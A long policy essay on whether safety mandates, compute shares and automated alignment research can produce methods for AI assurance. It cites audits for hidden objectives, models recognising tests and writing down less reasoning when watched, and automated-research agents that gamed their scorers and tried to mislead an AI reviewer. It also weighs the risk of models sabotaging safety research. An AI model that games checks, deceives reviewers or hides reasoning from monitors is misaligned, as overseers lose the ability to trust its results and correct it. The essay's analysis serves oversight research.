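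This is some of the best evidence that funding can produce new ideas in AI safety. A small group of well-supported researchers came up with the explanation and the method, and finding millions of features in a large model took a lot of computing power. Researchers following a fixed list of tests in 2019 would not have found the explanation or the method.

Interpretability research has had mixed practical results. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, but also searches of the training data and ordinary questioning of the model, so interpretability doesn't fully explain their success. In the same month, Google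 DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

By 2026 some of this work had entered a published safety assessment. In May Anthropic described natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. The method can detect suspicions the model does not write down, which auditors could not measure by counting written ones.

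This finding makes clean test results less reassuring, though the method, like others of its kind, detects an unknown share of cases. If it detects only half of the cases in which the model recognises a test, the true figure for benchmarks is 32 to 52 percent. As with audits for hidden goals, more money could help researchers measure that share, in this case by planting known thoughts in many models.

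A regulator could use such a figure to decide how far to discount a developer's tests. It would be weaker evidence that the model has no bad goals, because auditors would need to know that such a goal leaves internal signs they can recognise, even when the model acquired it by accident. Anthropic's own case on sabotage still relies on several other kinds of evidence, which the internal evidence is not yet strong enough to replace.

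## Whether automated research can turn compute into assurance methods

Human researchers made the advances in interpretability, and experienced researchers are scarce. A developer can buy computing power much faster than it can train supervisors, so if AI agents could do safety research, the money from a mandate might pay for agents to do some of the missing researchers' work and perhaps supply some of the missing ideas. Anthropic published two experiments on this in 2026, and in both, the agents beat experienced researchers at tasks a computer could score.

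### Nine agents and a hidden answer key

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this now by having a small, weak model teach a stronger one. The weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly. The aim is to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would have reached with correct labels. The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

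PGR = (strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (result with correct labels − weak teacher's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23 on a task about which chat answers people prefer. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

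In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. This gave the agents a large advantage, because the test partly became practice material. Some agents changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted, and learned the correct answer from whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

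The best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, produced a gain of half a point, within the noise. Anthropic described the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale.

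A computer could score the task because the researchers already had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The scoring formula also requires the result obtained with correct labels, which nobody would have for a model more capable than its supervisors.

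Anthropic thinks such work could still help with research that nobody can score today. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many settings, developers could use them to train other agents to judge that research. Anthropic also suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are likely to work.

### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

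In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried automated research on ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. These include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, and compliance with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about half an hour.

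Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent, but a geometric mean of 40 percent. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

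For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly carried over to Petri, an automated audit that uses longer conversations to provoke bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The results did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark, so people had to build several good and varied tests before the agents could produce useful results.

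For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea and earned $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips.

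But the researchers had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which probably reflects the lack of trial runs as much as the quality of the ideas. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

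In a fairer test of human direction, agents in 30 new runs had to start with one human idea per run, which they could later drop, while agents in another 30 runs chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that agents don't need an experienced researcher to pick the approach once someone has set the target. But all the agents had read the same human-written literature and followed it closely. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on one published approach.

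Pushing agents towards new ideas sometimes helped. Two further runs accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, and these methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The trial closest to real development used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's Petri score to 65 percent, while the released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, so the result is weaker evidence than a good score on an unseen test.

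### What "well-characterised" leaves out

Researchers can benchmark a failure only if they know how to provoke it and recognise it in the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one. Other failures may appear only after days of work, which would leave agents with far fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

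Their list does not cover the sabotage claim. The deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, which can show up in a single conversation. A model that waited for a real opportunity to cause harm could do well on every benchmark, so an agent trying to raise the model's scores would have nothing to correct.

The experiment also produced ways to reduce bad behaviour, whereas an assurance method has to show how much of it remains. These aims can conflict because, after agents have spent days improving a score, the model may have learned to do well on that kind of test, which makes a high score weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the results, acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks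 can measure common failures.

### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, two research questions that no computer could score. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data, a smaller version of the coverage problem in safety testing. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

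The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, and their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and wrote up the negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

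A bigger budget probably would not have fixed either paper, because both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the second question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its credits in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

Two questions are a very small sample. By the earlier formula for a clean record, failing both is compatible with a success rate as high as 78 percent, although neither paper came close to succeeding. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

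The same model found strong methods within hours when it could use a score to see which attempts were working, but made little progress when it had to judge them itself. The two experiments also used different tools and different numbers of agents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having a score.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a much larger project with a similar pattern, in which AI agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks. In a blind comparison, the AI studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour but lower on novelty. Only 20 percent introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. That is still about 187 studies with something new, which gives some support to the idea that volume can make up for weak judgement. But someone has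 to find out which of the 187 matter, and reviewers who read only the text missed errors in the code.

### Scores for the wrong part of the problem

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) compares automated research to fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of inputs and look for crashes. Fuzz testing works well because a crash is easy to recognise. Automated research needs an equally reliable signal, and the paper argues that an AI judge can't replace independent validation.

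Such signals are harder to get in safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance and adjust the training. Safety researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it causes harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as test behaviour or internal signals, and judge what these imply about real use. People can be systematically wrong in those judgements, so training agents to win human approval wouldn't necessarily make the agents right. The same spending on agents could therefore speed up capability research more than assurance research.

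Some assurance work has usable scores, such as the share of planted sabotage that a monitor catches, and AI agents could probably help improve these scores quickly. But assurance lacks such scores for its central claims, including the claim that a model would not attempt sabotage.

More automated research also means more results to check. The August experiment produced 1,601 methods. Spending an hour on each would take one person about 40 working weeks and cost $240,000 at the rate paid to the human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if agents can do only some parts of research, extra compute becomes less valuable unless human labour grows with it. A mandate that paid for more agents but not more reviewers could run into this limit.

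### Safety research by the system under examination

Anthropic gives altering the results of safety research as an example of sabotage, and automated research would give a model many chances to do it. In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from a run with detected cheating.

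Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed these cases, but the agents ran on the same model, so it may have shared their blind spots. If the checks caught only half of the cheating, the true rate was about 4.9 percent. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the results are weak evidence about how well the checks would work against a model that was.

Bowkis and colleagues think automated safety research could mislead developers even if no model attempts sabotage. Training for human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes, so many agreeing studies can give false confidence.

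Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of missing a model's bad goals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and none can detect the goals when it is wrong, the chance is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 10 percent

A thousand more studies based on the same assumption would barely change this figure. A study that did not need the assumption could lower it considerably, but someone would first have to notice the assumption and think of a way around it.

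Human researchers share mistaken assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and physicists gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an AI developer may release a dangerous model before researchers discover such a mistake.

### A bet on theory

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote that warning, now leads a large attempt to make automated safety research work. 80,000 Hours introduces him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit whose founding team comes from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical learning theory to AI. In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026).

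According to Resolution, the grant consists of a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and compute needs. Even an organisation that expects to buy large amounts of automated research therefore has to find people to direct it. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers.

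They want reasons, established before training, to expect that a model's good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can test safely. One example would be a theorem that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. They argue for automating this work because theory gives agents more ways to discover that they are wrong. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs.

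Machine-checked proof would make part of this work scorable. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, as with the seL4 kernel, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. Agents could then make thousands of attempts, and nobody would need to trust the agent that found a valid proof.

But the program checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An agent might prove that every training method with properties A and B produces a safe model. If no method can have both properties, the proof is valid but useless. An agent rewarded for completing proofs could produce useless ones like this, much as the April agents exploited flaws in their scoring. A person would still have to judge whether the theorem's definition of "safe" rules out sabotage and whether its assumptions roughly describe a real AI model.

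Resolution's founders accept much of this. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They do not aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves, and expect their proofs to cover simplified cases instead. Some of the mathematics will be informal, so a proof-checking program could not score it. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the models they use are honest.

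Theory could still help rule out bad approaches. In the earlier example, a poor test left 505 of 1,000 candidate methods, of which only ten worked. If theoretical arguments ruled out nine tenths of the remaining failures and none of the working methods, about 60 would be left, and one in six would work. Proof that a popular approach can't succeed would also save money, though it would not give a regulator a method to use instead.

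### What would show that compute can buy ideas

None of these experiments produced an idea that made a stronger safety claim possible. Agents' ability to do so could be tested by having them rediscover something people already know. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes 100 tasks based on published papers. Each task gives agents the earlier research and the unsolved problem but withholds the paper's method and findings. A version for assurance research could ask agents to explain why single neurons respond to several unrelated things, the puzzle that led to sparse autoencoders. The agents' model would have to predate the published answer, so recent discoveries would be more practical to use.

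Unpublished questions avoid that difficulty. A funder could collect 30 from assurance researchers and have agents attempt each one with compute budgets of $3,000, $30,000 and $300,000, for about $10 million in total. The researchers would grade the results without knowing the budget. If larger budgets led to more accepted answers, the funder could buy publishable ideas with compute at a known price. If even the largest budget produced no accepted answers, the true success rate for similar questions would probably be below 10 percent.

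A publishable idea may still be of little use in a safety case. Agents would provide more convincing evidence if they devised a new way to detect bad goals and it worked on models they had never seen. Independent researchers would need to include models whose bad behaviour had arisen by accident, and record the agents' predictions before revealing which models these were. If detection improved as the agents got more compute, with no extra help from people, the money would have bought an assurance method that depended on a new idea. If the agents only improved scores on tests that people had already designed, compute would be replacing labour, and people would still have to supply the missing ideas.

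## What different mandates would pay for

A mandate would pay for experiments like these only if they helped a developer comply, which depends largely on what the law requires. It could require developers to prove that a model is safe before they train or release it. It could instead set a minimum share of computing power or budget for safety research, or make developers disclose what they do and let outsiders audit it. The main American bills of late 2026 mostly take this last approach, which needs the least new science.

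### Proof before training or release

A proof rule needs a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, has suggested as an example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculated what a limit close to this would demand in an imagined 18-month period that ends with AI outperforming the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Without safety research, the last model in that period would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research would have to halve the danger almost six times:

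log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8

Gan's scenario assumes that a developer putting all its compute into safety research would achieve a halving every 2.9 months, or the whole reduction in about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive, the whole reduction would take about 34 months, and the developer would miss the limit even with a year's delay, which allows 30 months in total. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator setting such a limit would not know whether it would amount to a short delay or a ban.

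A proof rule has the advantage of giving missing ideas a commercial value. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month, but the regulator won't approve it without a better way to detect hidden goals. A research programme with a 5 percent chance of bringing approval forward by a year would be worth up to $300 million to the developer. If the developer could release the model anyway, it would have little commercial reason to pay for the programme.

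But a developer could comply more cheaply. It could narrow its claim to a few customers and uses, or write a longer safety case around the same evidence. If the rule covered only public release, the developer could keep the model for its own staff, where sabotage of research is a particular worry. It could also ask for more time, as carmakers did under the Clean Air Act.

The main American bills don't go this far. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes a case that shows the difference. Testers found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A proof rule would have blocked the release on that basis.

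Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave the burden of proof with the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger. That danger would have to involve more than $1 billion of damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. If testers couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, the department would probably not have enough evidence to block it.

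Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an emergency shutdown power, but thezvi noted on a first look in *AI #179 Part 2* that it doesn't require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

In early November, Anthropic's text was still a private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. By early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a second essay on slowing AI development. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that the essay names five elements Amodei thinks any effective law should contain.

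### A minimum share of compute

A rule that reserves a share of compute for safety avoids the question of proof, because an auditor only has to check where the compute went. On 19 November, the pseudonymous forum author ptd (2026) proposed a floor of 25 percent that would rise as models improved, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one number, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

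The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, at the low end. To set the trigger, ptd compares the worst nuclear accident, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, which did $3–6 billion. If every 5 points on the index doubled the danger, a 36-point rise would multiply it by about 147, turning $3–6 billion of damage into roughly $440–880 billion.

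ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison has a further problem for assurance, because much of a plant's safety spending buys containment buildings and backup cooling that engineers already know how to design. It shows what an industry can afford, but not how much research it takes to find a missing method.

Dean and Larsen propose limiting capability research instead. In their hypothetical example, capability work, including customer traffic that the company later trains on, falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute. Of the 46 points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to checking requests for misuse and only 7 to non-capability research. Their rule would mainly slow AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems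 rapidly improve their successors. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team, which it disbanded in May 2024, shows how a voluntary share can fail. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which could mean very different amounts. If OpenAI had reserved a fifth of its 2023 compute for the team while its total compute doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 1.25 percent by the end of the four years the pledge covered.

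The team seems to have received even less than that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Because the team lasted less than a year, the episode is weak evidence of what a fifth of a laboratory's compute would have achieved, but it does show the weakness of promises that nobody can enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped another voluntary promise, its pledge to pause if it couldn't be certain a model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

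A legal floor would be harder to abandon, but a floor measured in compute favours research that uses a lot of it. A developer could meet it with larger audits, constant monitoring and automated researchers, while a mathematician's work on a theory of generalisation would add almost nothing to the total. There could also be too few researchers. A quarter of what Anthropic appears to spend on compute for training, research and internal use would be about $3 billion a year, or $5 million for each of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety research anywhere in 2025.

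### A model in which compute buys safety

Gan's model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers is the most detailed attempt to work out what a larger safety share would achieve. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and the expert-beating AI described above. At full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. In the model, the chance of irreversibly losing control of AI during those months is 75 percent, a figure based on the AI Futures Project's judgement.

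Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous:

knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%))

danger = danger without safety research × e^(−knowledge)

The first ½ stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as learning from studying models already in use. The square root gives diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises learning by only about a fifth.

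A regulator now lets the laboratory take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Taking compute at a steady rate raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and lowers the risk to 58 percent. If the laboratory instead gives safety research more than a third of its compute at first and cuts the share back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the risk falls to 51 percent. Early research works better because its results protect all the later models. Customers also lose less early on, because the laboratory has less compute and weaker models to serve them with.

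These results assume that compute reliably turns into safety knowledge, which is the point in dispute, and the model has no term for ideas or experienced people. Gan set the rate at 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement of the risk in a world where developers have to make safety cases, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. At a rate of 0.086, the ordinary 5 percent share already makes the last model 79 percent less dangerous than it would be without safety research. Gan says the results show what those judgements imply and are not estimates.

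The table applies Gan's equations to the steady 14.8 percent share and varies how productive safety research is. It keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Risk with the larger safety share |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 42% |
| As assumed | 58% |
| Half | 66% |
| One tenth | 73% |
| Zero | 75% |

Someone who thinks assurance research lacks ideas would choose a row near the bottom, where the same sacrifice by customers achieves almost nothing. The model can't show which row is right.

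Low productivity in safety research also changes where its compute should come from. Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety research more time but also means the laboratory uses each dangerous model for longer. At the assumed productivity, the extra time matters more. When Gan lowered productivity to less than about 16 percent of that level, the longer exposure mattered more, and taking compute from customers reduced the danger more than taking it from capability research. If the laboratory learned nothing from safety research, moving compute there from capability research would raise the risk.

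### Which research counts as safety

Gan also found that a regulator who set the shares without knowing whether safety work advances capability as a side effect could end up with a risk 7 to 11 percentage points higher than a regulator who knew. A share rule would give developers a strong motive to exploit that uncertainty.

In Dean and Larsen's example, the split is 64 percent for capability research and 4 percent for other research. A company with that split could meet a 25 percent floor on research compute by relabelling about a fifth of its capability work as safety research, without changing any experiments.

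Benchmarks wouldn't necessarily reveal this. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability, including those on widely used tests of truthfulness and ethics. A developer could therefore report progress on such tests just by training a more capable model. That progress may still be useful, since a model that knows more makes fewer false statements, but it is no reason for a regulator to count the training as safety research.

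Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to apply even if companies reframe their work. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research presented as something else, and they mostly ignore activities that use little compute. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but this would leave no compute for improving safety.

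Dean and Larsen would add spot checks, in which companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random in proportion to their compute. They want companies to report the figures where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures.

Strict definitions can hold back assurance research. *Defining alignment research* argues that research is very hard to sort by its effects, because great research often connects fields in ways that become clear only along the way. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars, for example, ended up with laws for objects on Earth. A theory of how training generalises would be one of the most useful results for assurance, but it would almost certainly help developers train more capable models too. Dean and Larsen's rule counts any work with a capability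 benefit as capability research, so the cap would apply to large experiments towards such a theory. A share rule that is easy to cheat would fund capability research, but closing the loopholes might restrict some of the research most likely to produce a missing idea.

### Disclosure with outside audit

Disclosure rules are closest to becoming general practice. The FRONTIER Act would turn the approach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into federal law, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on their models, risks from internal use, and incidents. Anthropic's draft would require similar documents and add regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. In the framework behind the draft, the rules apply only to companies that develop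 very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

Under a disclosure mandate, a developer would pay for tests it already knows how to run, people to write reports, and evaluators' fees. It could comply fully by admitting that it has no good evidence about sabotage. That admission would put pressure on the developer only if customers, investors or lawmakers reacted to it.

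Both federal bills would also replace some state law. For that reason, Thezvi called Anthropic's draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A weak federal rule that replaced a stronger state rule could therefore reduce the legal pressure for assurance research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is weaker still. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the accord's controls and audits, so none is legally required to. The accord also sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan notes.

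OpenAI cites the accord as the reason for its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Thezvi considers the agreements valuable but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. But Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. If many evaluators listed such questions and said why they couldn't assess them, regulators would learn whether evaluators most often lacked money, access, skilled people or a method.

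*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all the stronger rules depend on audited disclosure of compute. Without it, a developer could run a forbidden training job, or switch off a required safeguard, on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

The table sets out what each rule would probably do, depending on what limits assurance research.

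| Rule | If money is the limit | If ideas are the limit | If experienced people are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before training or release | Developers pay for bigger audits and tests, and approvals follow after a delay | Releases stop, or the regulator accepts weaker evidence. Developers have a strong reason to fund long shots | Developers hire the best reviewers away from the regulator, and approvals slow down |
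| Minimum share for safety research | Researchers quickly run experiments they already know how to run | Developers run many more of the known tests, with some chance of an unplanned discovery | Compute goes to automated research that few people can direct or check |
| Disclosure and audit | Safety budgets change little unless bad reports embarrass developers | The public learns that evidence is missing, but developers release the models anyway | A few evaluators review many models, so each review is shallow |

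A share rule works best if money is the limit, because the research happens even when a developer would prefer not to pay for it. Only a proof rule makes a missing idea valuable to the developer, but it is also the most likely to produce paperwork that doesn't make systems safer if no one finds the idea. None of the mandates adds many experienced people unless the law also funds their training.

### Whether time helps where money does not

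In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the development of more capable models until safety research can catch up. His reasons, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, were that AI systems now speed up the development of their successors, which leaves less time between generations, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and other governments would eventually join them. Altman and Elon Musk supported the call on the same day.

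Amodei thinks a slowdown could give safety research an extra year or two, and that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan replies that extra time is valuable only if research turns it into protection, and calls Amodei's view of productivity a reason for optimism but not a number a regulator can rely on.

Time does help with some things that money can't buy. Research that has to happen in order can continue, and junior researchers gain experience. Two more years of growth at 21 percent would increase the number of technical safety researchers by 46 percent. In the earlier illustration with 50 research projects, 2 percent of projects eventually succeed, after 15 years on average. The chance of having a usable method is 25 percent after five years, and after seven it is:

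1 − (1 − 0.02 × (1 − e^(−7/15)))^50 ≈ 31 percent

Ten times as many projects raised the five-year chance to 42 percent, even though the extra ones were only a tenth as promising. So more money helps more than more time if the extra projects have modest promise, though more time helps even if they are worthless.

A slowdown wouldn't help all research equally. Evaluators would have fewer new generations of models on which to test their forecasts. Lifland also warns that if a slowdown only delays large training runs, better methods would keep accumulating and could cause a sudden jump in capability when the runs resume. Slowing the research behind those methods would avoid this, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want to limit research compute.

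Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. If so, a year or two of research would leave most of the problem unsolved. He recommends that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they develop products. That approach suits failures that developers notice in ordinary use better than sabotage by a model that hides what it is doing, because nobody would see the sabotage and know to revise the practices.

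American competition law also makes it easier for companies to agree to fund safety research together than to agree to slow development. A court could treat an agreement to slow down as a restriction on output, and an agreement that only restricts output is illegal whatever its purpose. According to Holland & Knight, a court would see an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own schedule. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A law imposing the slowdown would remove the need for a private agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure the benefits would outweigh the risk of badly designed regulation. They want the government to define danger thresholds now and push companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only if AI crosses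 them.

Foreign rivals limit how much time a national law can provide. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. A year is enough to enlarge an audit and have outsiders repeat it, but not to train many new supervisors, whose training may take three to five years.
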